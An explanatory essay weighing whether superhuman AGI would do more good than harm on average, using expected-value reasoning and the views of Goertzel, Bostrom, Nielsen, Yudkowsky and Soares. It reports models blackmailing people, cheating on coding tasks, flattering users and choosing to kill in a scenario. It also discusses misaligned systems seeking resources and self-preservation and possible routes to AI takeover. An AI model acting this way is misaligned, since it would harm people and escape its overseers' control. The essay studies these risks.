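# Would superhuman artificial general intelligence do more good than harm on average across possible worlds?

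## What is being averaged, and compared with what?

Superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called transhuman AGI or superintelligence, is a hypothetical machine intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nobody knows how its arrival would turn out. Some researchers expect it to cure most diseases, some expect it to kill everyone, and many think either could happen. An overall verdict therefore has to average the good and harm across all possible outcomes, weighting each outcome by how likely it is.

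The word "general" distinguishes such a machine from narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as recognising images. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build AGI, defines AGI as a system that can perform every human cognitive task at superhuman speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom declines to define either term precisely, because his arguments do not depend on the exact boundary between them.

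The American government recently gave the phrase another meaning. President Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026 (its text appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*) that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so the phrase covers ordinary AI systems already in service. When Meta's chief AI officer warned that superintelligence "is arriving", readers of Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* needed a note that he meant machines far beyond the best human minds, not AI in general as in the president's order.

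People argued over the harms and benefits of AGI long before today's systems existed. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004) asked how to raise the odds that advanced technology leads to a good long-term future, and he expected AGI to be its main driver. In a 2010 post on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he criticised a belief he attributed to the circle around the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. The belief was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. Goertzel favoured building AGI, but he granted that the risks were significant and wrote of "difficult cost-benefit balances". In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he and the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, agreed that an uncontrolled explosion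 of machine intelligence could destroy everything people value and that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. They roughly agreed on how good and how bad the extremes were, but disagreed about how likely each was and how anyone could tell.

A possible world is one complete way things could turn out, given what people know now. In one, machines regrow the lost neurons of Alzheimer's patients and help governments avoid wars. In another, they pursue some project of their own and humanity does not survive it. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, and a person's credences over a complete list of worlds add up to 1. A heart surgeon can quote death rates from earlier operations, but nobody has a record of earlier launches of superintelligence, so credences have to take the place of statistics. The average is taken over a person's uncertainty about something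 that will happen once or not at all.

Much of that uncertainty concerns misalignment, a system's pursuit of goals that its makers did not intend and would not endorse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that a misaligned system need not be conscious or hostile. It might seek more resources and continued operation whatever its final goal is, because these help with many objectives. The paper adds that this does not imply every capable system must do so. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found extreme confidence hard to justify in either direction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes her judgement when discussing systems whose values turn out badly aligned.

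### The formula

Write w for a possible world and p(w) for the credence that it is the actual one. Let A(w) be the value of the future with AGI in the circumstances of that world, and B(w) the value of the future at the baseline, meaning what would happen without the AGI under discussion. Then:

**Average effect = Σ p(w) × [A(w) − B(w)]**

The sign Σ means "add up over all the worlds". The sum uses two values for each world, A(w) for the future with AGI and B(w) for the future without it. Only one of these futures happens in each world, so the other value describes what would have happened otherwise.

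The expected value is the average of the values of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The average effect of AGI is therefore the expected value with AGI minus the expected value at the baseline. Any unit of value works if it is used for both futures. The choice of zero point doesn't matter either, because adding 100 to every value on both sides doesn't change the difference.

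The effect of AGI is the value of the future with it minus the value of the future without it, so AGI can do harm even if the future with it is good. Suppose the future with AGI would be worth +5, a good future, and the future without it would be worth +8. The effect of AGI is then 5 − 8 = −3. AGI can also do good even if the future with it is bad. If the future with AGI is worth −4 and the future without it −10, the effect is −4 − (−10) = +6. A description of a wonderful or terrible future with AGI is therefore not enough to show whether AGI does good or harm without a description of the alternative.

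The alternative also includes whatever ordinary technology would have achieved without superintelligence. If narrower AI systems would have found a cure for some cancer by 2040, the benefit of a superintelligence finding it in 2035 is only that patients get it five years earlier.

### Never, later, or someone else

At least three baselines are in use, and people who seem to disagree about AGI are sometimes only using different ones.

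The simplest comparison is with a world where nobody ever builds AGI. Goertzel used it in his 2004 test, which was whether the state of things after the great change would be better than the states likely to exist without it. A world without AGI would still change and would have dangers of its own. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that other powerful technologies seem likely to raise the danger to civilisation. He therefore objects to comparing AGI with Russian roulette, because a healthy person who declines to play is unharmed. He compares the choice instead to that of a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to risk an operation, since refusing it is also dangerous, though the harm comes more slowly.

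How well the surgery comparison fits depends on who the patient is. Everyone now alive will die if medicine stays roughly as it is, so for each of them the condition is fatal. Humanity as a whole replaces its dead and might last a very long time without superintelligence. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist in his paper, and the analogy is strongest for them.

Another baseline is a world where AGI comes later. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the prohibition was to last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Someone can sign the statement and still believe that superintelligence would be better than none.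 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect almost certain death from superintelligence built soon and propose a ban of unlimited duration, but on Bostrom's reading even they seem to favour building it after a very long delay.

The remaining possibility is that if one builder stops, a rival goes ahead. After the institute published its statement, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. Goertzel had similarly written in 2010 that people would not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever he did with his own career. Against this baseline, both futures include superintelligence, so most of the stakes cancel out, leaving the difference between one builder's version and another's.

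An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a project to build AGI now has an 80% chance of a future worth +10 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe worth −10. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Suppose also that the rival is less careful, and that waiting makes success more likely but a little less valuable, since some people die in the meantime.

| Baseline | Expected value of the baseline | Effect of building now |
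|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AGI | 4 | 6 − 4 = +2 |
| AGI comes later (90% at +9, 10% at −10) | 7.1 | 6 − 7.1 = −1.1 |
| A less careful rival builds it (70% at +8, 30% at −10) | 2.6 | 6 − 2.6 = +3.4 |

The same project, with the same 20% risk, does good on average in two of the rows and harm in the third. All three results are valid, because the right comparison depends on who is deciding. A company that cannot stop its competitors may be right to compare itself with them, while governments negotiating a treaty that binds everyone should compare the project with everyone waiting.

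Races cause trouble because the two comparisons can both be correct and still favor opposite choices. Suppose two rivals each believe the figures in the table and think the other is the careless one. Each expects to gain 3.4 by building if the other would otherwise build, so both build. If they could trust each other to wait, the expected value would rise from 6 to 7.1. At least one of them must also be wrong about who is more careful. The case for building because a rival would therefore depends on facts about the rival that each builder has an interest in misjudging, and on whether an agreement could change what the rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that it sometimes could, because self-interest alone can make a moratorium possible when the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds what a country expects to gain from geopolitical supremacy.

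### Mostly good, or good on average

"More good than harm on average" can mean that AGI turns out well in most worlds, or that the gains outweigh the losses after each world is weighted. Either can easily be true without the other, and the formula uses the second meaning.

If AGI makes nine of ten equally likely worlds better by 1 and the tenth worse by 20, it does good in 90% of the worlds, but its average effect is (9 × 1 − 20) / 10 = −1.1. If instead nine worlds lose 1 each and one gains 20, AGI does harm in 90% of the worlds, but its average effect is +1.1.

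A person can thus expect AGI to go well and consistently hold that it does more harm than good on average. With these values, the average would turn positive only if the credence in the bad world fell from one in ten to below one in 21, or about 4.8%. Similarly, an optimist can expect AGI to go badly but hold that it does more good than harm on average because of a rare, extremely good outcome. A forecast of the most likely outcome is therefore a poor guide to the average when unlikely outcomes would bring much larger benefits or harms.

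The average effect of AGI depends only on the spread of values across possible worlds with AGI and the spread without it. The share of worlds that AGI improves also depends on which future without AGI each future with AGI would replace. Suppose three equally likely worlds would be worth 1, 2 and 3 with AGI. If they would be worth 0, 1 and 2 without it, respectively, AGI improves every world by 1. If they would instead be worth 2, 0 and 1 without it, the effects are −1, +2 and +2, so AGI makes one world in three worse. The average effect is +1 in both cases. Claims about how often AGI would do good therefore need more evidence than claims about its average effect, because they depend on matching each future with an alternative that nobody will ever observe.

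Another error is to count possible worlds without weighting them by how likely they are. An old argument for pessimism is that a mind drawn at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably be indifferent to human beings. Goertzel found that claim about random minds reasonably plausible in 2010, but by 2012 he was answering that nobody proposes to build a random mind. Engineers choose designs, train systems on particular material and test the results. Whether their choices are good enough is a separate dispute. The formula requires credences about what people will actually build, which a count of possible minds doesn't provide.

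### Worlds that build AGI, and what building does

The answer also depends on which worlds are included in the average. We could forecast how good the future will be if somebody builds AGI, or estimate how much better or worse building AGI would make things. These give different answers whenever the worlds where somebody builds AGI also differ in other ways from the worlds where nobody does.

They may well differ. Suppose half of all possible worlds contain careful civilisations and half contain careless ones, and that careful civilisations are more likely to wait. The figures below are again invented.

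| | Careful civilisations | Careless civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all worlds | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that they build AGI | 20% | 80% |
| Value without AGI | 8 | 0 |
| Value with AGI | 18 | −6 |
| Effect of AGI | +10 | −6 |

Of the worlds that build AGI, one in five is careful and the rest are careless, so their average value is 0.2 × 18 − 0.8 × 6 = −1.2. This is the right forecast for somebody who learns only that AGI has arrived. Across all the worlds in the same table, however, building AGI has an average effect of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = +2.

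Comparing worlds that have AGI with worlds that lack it would mislead even more. The worlds without AGI are mostly careful ones, with an average value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4. The gap between the two groups is −1.2 − 6.4 = −7.6. Of that 7.6, 4.8 arises because careful civilisations, which do better even without AGI, are more common in the worlds that lack it. The remaining 2.8 is the average harm AGI does in the worlds that have it (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8).

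The −2.8 and the +2 are both average causal effects, but they have opposite signs because they cover different worlds. Similarly, a drug's average effect on everybody can differ from its average effect on the patients who choose to take it. Someone who asks whether AGI, as it is likely to come about, would do more good than harm needs the −2.8. The +2 is the answer to a stranger question, about what would happen if AGI arrived regardless of how careful its builders were. Selection could also work in the other direction. If only well-organised civilisations managed to build superintelligence, the worlds with AGI would be better than a random draw.

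All of these calculations treat AGI as one thing that either arrives or does not. Bostrom concedes that it may come through gradual advances and deployments, but he assumes a single launch because that makes the structure easier to see. Goertzel raised a deeper complication in 2004. The future may settle into the same state however people get there, or humanity may merely join a domain that other minds already occupy. In either case, it is enough to ask whether that state is better than the alternative. But choices made now may instead lead to very different futures, some better than the baseline and some worse. The average would then cover many kinds of AGI, and people could change it by changing which kind they build. Goertzel had no idea how to assess the probability of each possibility.

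### The four inputs

Calculating a number from the formula requires four inputs: the outcomes, their probabilities, their values and a rule for combining them.

The list of outcomes has to be more detailed than "success" and "disaster". An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. Sienicki and Sienicki divide such catastrophes into human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. After an irreversible collapse, people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. Under permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may still live in material comfort. Giving all three the same value is already a large moral judgement, and so is leaving out worlds where AGI changes less than either side expects.

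The average also depends on the probability of each outcome, and evidence for one step towards an outcome is not enough to show that the outcome is likely. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that showing how AI could cause severe disruption falls well short of showing how it could cause extinction, because people might intervene, adapt or recover. They give no probability for any of their endpoints. Where the evidence does not support a single probability, a person may assign a range, which makes the average a range too. In the example with gains of 1 and a loss of 20, a probability of 3% to 10% for the bad world gives an average between +0.37 and −1.1.

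Forecasts can't settle disagreements about values. Someone who cares only about happiness might tolerate a future in which people are comfortable but powerless, while someone who cares about self-government would see it as a catastrophe. In his 2004 essay, Goertzel reasoned that if only happiness counts, the best possible universe might be a single unending wave of bliss with no thought or individual life left in it. He found this unsatisfactory and added growth as a value. He then noticed that a universe devoted to happiness and growth might well dispense with human beings, so he added choice, while admitting that the three values can conflict and would need weights. The answer also depends on whether future people count or only those alive today, and on how to score a world in which a few gain and many lose.

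The last input is the rule for combining values and probabilities. Expected value multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the results, so a 10% chance of losing 20 counts as much as a certain loss of 2. Not everyone accepts that these are equal when the loss would fall on the whole species. A cautious person might turn down the bet with nine losses of 1 and one gain of 20, even though its average is +1.1, because it will probably leave everyone worse off. The rule can also fail to produce an answer, since with infinitely many worlds and no limit on how good or bad they can be, the sum may not converge.

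## Why do some expect the average to be good?

The case for expecting a good average starts with how people would fare without superhuman AGI. In his 2010 IEET post, Goertzel observed that many people die every day, many others are miserable, and several technologies under development could do enormous damage. He suspected unaided human minds could not manage those dangers. A beneficial AGI could cure diseases, extend life, invent further technologies and stop malicious people from misusing the dangerous ones. He concluded that holding back on AGI because of speculative worries would be an extremely bad idea.

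Goertzel wrote the post after readers told him they hoped his AGI project would fail. One compared going ahead without being completely certain it was safe to committing the Holocaust. He answered, half joking, that anyone who avoids creating beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns is "killing my grandma". His serious point was that doing nothing also has victims, who are easy to overlook because they would have died anyway.

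Calling AGI "beneficial" assumes the answer, however, because people can only choose an AGI that may turn out to be beneficial. If the chance is 60%, forgoing it deprives his grandmother of a 60% chance of a cure and spares her whatever happens in the other 40% of cases. The cure would also have to arrive in her lifetime.

Goertzel's critics accept much of this. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser agreed that involuntary death is bad, that the right technology could prevent it, and that humanity is on a risky course in any case.

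### Protection against other technologies

In his 2004 essay, Goertzel worried most about genetic engineering and molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom. He thought it might one day become so easy to destroy all life on Earth that somebody of moderate intelligence would do it.

He considered six ways to prevent this. He didn't believe people would give up advanced technology, since each step brings practical benefits. He also didn't believe social reform could rid people of violence and paranoia. He found technical safeguards somewhat plausible, but thought that a single technology that escaped them could be fatal and that enforcing them would take a worldwide police state. He had more faith in altering human nature through genes or direct changes to the brain, but expected many people to refuse. The other two options used AGI, either to control the development of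 dangerous technologies or to stop people from misusing them. A small group could build such a system without first persuading everyone else, although he thought the ethical course was to persuade most of humanity that the risk was worth taking.

Whether AGI would make humanity safer overall depends partly on two risks. The background risk is the yearly risk of catastrophe for as long as nobody launches superintelligence, and the transition risk is the one-off risk of launching it. Suppose the background risk is 0.2% a year. Humanity then has about an 82% chance of lasting a century, because 0.998 multiplied by itself 100 times is 0.819. Suppose also that a successful superintelligence would cut the yearly risk to 0.05%, which raises the chance of lasting the century to 95.1%. Launching improves humanity's chances if:

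**(1 − transition risk) × 0.951 > 0.819**

The transition risk must therefore be below about 14%. If the background risk were ten times smaller and superintelligence cut it by the same proportion, the limit would be about 1.5%. So people who think biotechnology and nanotechnology are very dangerous have more reason to accept a risky launch.

The calculation assumes that superintelligence would lower the yearly risk. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen doubts this, though he also worries about other technologies. He describes how researchers accidentally made mousepox far deadlier, which raised concern that someone could do the same to smallpox. He expects superintelligence to speed up such discoveries and make them available to more people. Even a perfectly obedient system could do great damage if used by a group like Aum Shinrikyo,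 a doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone.

If superintelligence did not seem near, Nielsen would probably leave the problem to future generations, because people have dealt surprisingly well with the dangers of technology so far. If superintelligence raised the yearly risk in the example from 0.2% to 0.3%, launching it would reduce humanity's chances even if the transition carried no risk.

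A defender of Goertzel can reply that the order of discovery matters, since people are safer if a superintelligence develops a vaccine before anyone makes the pathogen. Nielsen accepts that order can matter, as when a country builds a missile shield before its rivals have missiles. But he thinks the only defence against some inventions might be to prevent their development. Prevention would require something like the guardian AGI in Goertzel's 2004 essay, which would search surveillance data for plots and perhaps scan human brains around the world for dangerous thoughts. Goertzel disliked the idea but thought it might prove the best option. Anyone who values privacy or freedom of thought would have to subtract the loss of either from the benefits of protection.

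### Better odds without proof

Goertzel doubts that anyone can prove in advance that a practical AGI will be safe. His plan in the 2010 IEET post was to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and scientists' helpers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity would then know much more when deciding what to do next. It might build a superhuman AGI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and prevent dangerous technologies from going wrong.

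The option to pause could raise the average a lot. Suppose a superhuman AGI is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 compared with the baseline. Launching it without tests has an expected value of −5. If tests on early systems catch 80% of the bad designs and people don't launch those, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × (−20) = +3. So even someone who gives disaster a 50% chance could support starting the research.

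Those gains depend on people stopping after a bad result, but Goertzel did not believe that humanity would voluntarily halt technological progress. If builders continue even after bad results, the expected value goes back to −5. The tests also have to reveal the behavior of much stronger systems. Goertzel expected fairly gradual progress, and thought a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, was very unlikely until a system had clearly shown human-level intelligence. That would give researchers time to learn from weaker systems.

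Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, proposed measures to make AGI more likely to be friendly, without guaranteeing it. They recommended that developers give an AGI the capacity for ethical understanding and teach it in stages, much as people teach children. They also recommended keeping its early self-improvement slow, involving people closely, and creating a community of AGIs that can correct a member that goes wrong.

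Their last recommendation was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so a project started early would move more slowly than the same project started ten years later, leaving more time to work out the ethics. A late start would make it easier for people with little concern for ethics to rush ahead. In 2012 they judged progress slow enough for ethical theory to keep up. By 2025 Goertzel expected AGI around 2029, possibly sooner, which leaves much less time.

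Goertzel and Pitt also favoured open development, because outsiders can find flaws in a public design. They admitted that terrorists could copy the code, and that they could not weigh these considerations rigorously. They also could not estimate how much their nine measures would improve the odds. They wanted systems "significantly more likely than not" to be friendly, but the average outcome could still be bad. For example, a 60% chance of +10 and a 40% chance of −20 give an expected value of −2.

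Goertzel's *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Goertzel expects people to create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He thinks how they turn out will depend on their design, who controls them and what work they learn from. He wants thousands or millions of people to help govern them, so that no single owner's narrow aims dominate. He also warns that, before superintelligence arrives, automation could destroy jobs faster than new ones appear. If poorer countries then cannot support the unemployed, the result could be terrorism and fascist crackdowns, which would be terrible conditions for raising an AGI.

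These reasons for optimism apply to the kind of AGI Goertzel wants to build. His team is developing a system called Hyperon because he thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, lack the design needed for human-level AGI. If a company pursuing profit or an army pursuing victory builds AGI first by another route, many of his reasons no longer apply. He considers AGI in the hands of a few narrow or incompetent actors far more dangerous than open development. The average outcome of AGI, however it arrives, therefore depends on how likely his preferred conditions are, which he doesn't estimate.

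### Scientific benefits by late 2026

Current AI systems, though not superhuman AGI, offer some evidence about whether machine intelligence can speed up discovery. The most dramatic results so far are in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dividing 722 by 4,000 does not give a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and several manuscripts can concern one problem.

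One day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, and seven seemed relevant to him. Only one of those seven had a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

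Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such proofs by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A computer check doesn't remove the need for human judgement. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the computer-checked proof, written in Lean, does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a correct solution.

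OpenAI also announced on October 26 that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five outside physicists said on November 10 that they were satisfied with the proof, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written argument. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten called the proof a very important milestone but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work.

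Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the prize problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof. The five physicists later released the written argument, and Woit wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he found few of the new ideas he thinks the subject needs.

These results support the claim that machines can do difficult research quickly, especially where a computer can check the answer. They are much weaker evidence that superintelligence would soon cure most diseases. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that mathematical ability could speed up medicine and engineering, but medical research also depends on observation, sometimes over many years. Even if a machine designed a drug for ageing in an afternoon, it might still need years to find out whether the drug works. Nielsen expects superintelligence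 to remove many of today's bottlenecks, for instance by using robots to gather data, but he also expects new ones to appear.

### Could narrower AI deliver most of the benefits?

If AI systems short of superintelligence can already advance science, they may deliver some of the promised benefits, and only the remaining benefits would count in favour of superintelligence.

The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which expected good and expected harm are equal. Suppose a world without advanced AI is worth 0, success with superintelligence is worth 10, and a catastrophe is worth −40. The break-even risk is then 20%, because 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40. Now suppose narrower AI alone would bring the world to 8. Success with superintelligence would then add only 2, while a catastrophe would take the world from 8 to −40, a loss of 48. The break-even risk falls to 4%, because 0.96 × 2 = 0.04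 × 48.

Goertzel's 2004 essay describes a version of this alternative in which the guardian AGI could be only a bit smarter than people and have no drive to improve itself. He considered this a much easier engineering problem. People under its protection could still have cheap energy and food, effective medicine and freedom from economic need, and he thought such a society might be a utopia. If he was right, people could have most of the benefits they want from superintelligence without building it, though he feared that a government or other power bloc would build the guardian for its own ends.

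Goertzel preferred to go further because he values growth beyond the human condition. For someone who shares that value, the comparison might be between 8 and 1,000, and the break-even risk would be far higher. People who mainly want longer, healthier lives have less reason to accept the additional risk unless curing ageing requires superintelligence, and nobody knows whether it does.

A world that stays with narrow AI may also be hard to maintain. Goertzel and Pitt argued that experts have no clear boundary between narrow AI and early AGI, so governments could not easily allow one and ban the other. In 2010 Goertzel also listed narrow AI, along with nanotechnology and biotechnology, among the things that could wipe out humanity. These arguments suggest that a world with only narrow AI is less likely to last and less safe than it might seem, but they don't show that superintelligence would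 be better if people could keep to narrow AI.

### The record of past technologies

Optimists can also point out that people have usually gained from new technologies despite warnings about them. Goertzel ended his 2010 post by recalling that experiment and theory had grown together successfully for centuries. In his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", which Nielsen discusses, the mathematician John von Neumann drew some hope from humanity's record of surviving similar tests.

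The record is good evidence that new technologies tend to bring large benefits, but weaker evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. If civilisation had developed 1,000 technologies, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying it, it would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving them all (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A long run of successes is therefore compatible with each new technology carrying a risk that few people would knowingly accept.

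Past disasters were also limited in scale. Nielsen gives the example of Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people but could not threaten humanity as a whole. Societies could learn from such disasters because they survived them. Goertzel answers that people would make their mistakes with early AGIs, while the systems were still weak. That answer works for faults that appear early, but not for those that appear only when a system is too powerful to correct.

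### Does the case support a positive average?

In 2010 Goertzel admitted that he had no strong sense of how likely a good outcome would be if an AGI that seemed friendly, but had not been proven so, went through a hard takeoff. He also argued that showing that a disaster is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. He was right, but the average is positive only if the risk is low enough given the size of the possible gains and losses. The risk could be too high for that even if nobody has shown that a disaster is likely.

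Goertzel was much more hopeful about gradual development, so his uncertainty about hard takeoffs may not affect every case. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a hard takeoff and an 80% chance of gradual development, and that gradual development goes well 90% of the time. The probability of a good outcome is at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, even if every hard takeoff ends badly, and it rises to 92% if every hard takeoff ends well. If the possible gain and loss are equally large, the average is positive across this range. If the loss is four times as large as the gain, the average is positive only when the chance of success is above 80%, so the answer depends on how likely a hard takeoff is to end well, which Goertzel could not estimate.

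His argument can also rest on a comparison between futures with and without AGI, without an estimate of how likely AGI is to go well. If humanity would almost certainly destroy itself without AGI, even a modest chance of success with AGI would be an improvement. Goertzel said he suspected that advanced AGI was "our best hope for survival and growth" this century, but he gave no probability that humanity would fail without it. People who think humanity would probably survive without AGI should require much better odds of success before accepting the same argument.

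## Why do others expect it to be bad?

Most people who expect a bad average agree that a superintelligence with good aims would be enormously valuable, but they think people are very unlikely to get one. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the magazine Persuasion that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everybody on the planet dies. If the chance of success were 5%, the gain from success would have to be more than 19 times the loss from catastrophe for the average to be positive.

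### The argument Goertzel reconstructed

In 2010 Goertzel looked for a clear written argument that AGI without a proof of safety would probably end the human race. He found none, so he put one together in his IEET post from conversations and online material. It has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably be unfriendly to people, and might be willing to use the molecules in their bodies for something else.
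2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little or no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from a design without a proof of friendliness would very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

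Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows if the premises are true, but he found the last three hard to accept.

The conclusion is hard to reach with confidence because it depends on several steps whose probabilities multiply. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to a hard takeoff, an 80% chance that the resulting system's values then differ from human ones, and an 80% chance that the difference is fatal. The probability of extinction by this route is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The total probability of extinction could be higher, since AGI could also kill everyone without a hard takeoff, but near-certainty requires either near-certain steps or several separate routes to disaster.

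Goertzel gave several reasons for doubting that anyone could supply the proof. A proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics, which physicists sometimes revise. Nobody has turned "safe" or "friendly" into a goal precise enough for a proof to refer to. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to build. He expected any practical general intelligence to be partly unpredictable. If he is right about proofs and the four premises are true, people should never build AGI.

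### Drawing from the space of possible minds

As Goertzel objects, developers will not pick a mind at random. The chance of getting a friendly one depends on how strongly their methods favour friendly minds, so we can infer very little from the rarity of such minds alone. Suppose one possible mind in a million is friendly. If the methods favour each friendly mind a million times as much as each unfriendly one, the chance is about 50%. If they favour it a hundred million times as much, the chance is about 99%.

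A better version of the argument starts from the point, made in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that training rewards a system for what it does, while its reasons for doing it remain largely unknown. Suppose that for every friendly mind, 50 others behave equally well in training for some other reason. If developers select only on behaviour, all 51 are equally likely, so the chance of getting a friendly one is 1 in 51, or about 2%, however strict the selection is. The chance would be higher if their methods also favoured friendly motives over others that produce the same behaviour. Training on human writing might do this, but nobody knows how much.

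The premise that human values are fragile requires that a small error in a system's values can cause a very large loss. Goertzel considers human values fairly robust, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. But the creatures who hold them all have similar brains and limited power. A powerful system that held only two of the three values in his 2004 essay, happiness and growth but not choice, might still get rid of humanity.

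### The version in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bases its argument on how developers make current AI systems. Programmers write the instructions for traditional software, but *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, describes modern AIs as "grown, not crafted". Developers start with a network containing a huge number of adjustable values. Instead of writing goals into it, they use gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly changes these values slightly to improve the network's score on its training tasks.

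The largest AI systems are so complex that nobody fully understands them. In Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, a journalist who thinks extinction is probably very unlikely still praises the book for explaining this problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it would have been hard to predict from this that people would enjoy ice cream. They conclude in their book that a mature AI's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). Such a system could kill people as a side effect of using the world for something else.

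The argument has four steps, each of which needs something to be true.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Training produces goals that nobody chose | Many motives lead to good behaviour in training, and developers cannot tell which one they have produced |
| Those goals leave no room for people | The system cares too little about people to spare them and has no better use for them alive |
| There is no second try | The faults that matter remain hidden or uncorrected until the system is too strong to stop |
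| The system succeeds | Superior intelligence is enough to overcome human resistance and physical obstacles |

A review in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven. According to the review, the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

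In a blog post with the same title as the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also doubts that an AI would succeed so easily. He suspects that practical bottlenecks would get in the way of one scenario, in which an AI builds robot factories and releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the surface of the Earth within hours or days. But bottlenecks protect people only if they delay the AI long enough for people to notice the danger and respond, and an AI could spend years working around them.

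### Does the theory make testable predictions?

Barnett and colleagues, who write for the AI company Mechanize, argue that a theory about future superintelligence must also make predictions about earlier systems. Millions of people use AI every day in situations absent from its training data, and they rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from current systems. Their online appendix lists models that blackmailed people, chose to kill a human in a hypothetical scenario, cheated on programming tasks, flattered users excessively or fed users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so these cases suggest human drives rather than alien ones. They add that such behaviour is rare.

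Whether the drives are human or alien matters less than it may seem, because a blackmailer with human motives and superhuman abilities could still do enormous harm. Behaviour that is rare in one conversation will also occur often across millions of them. The reply works better against the claim that training produces motives entirely unlike our own.

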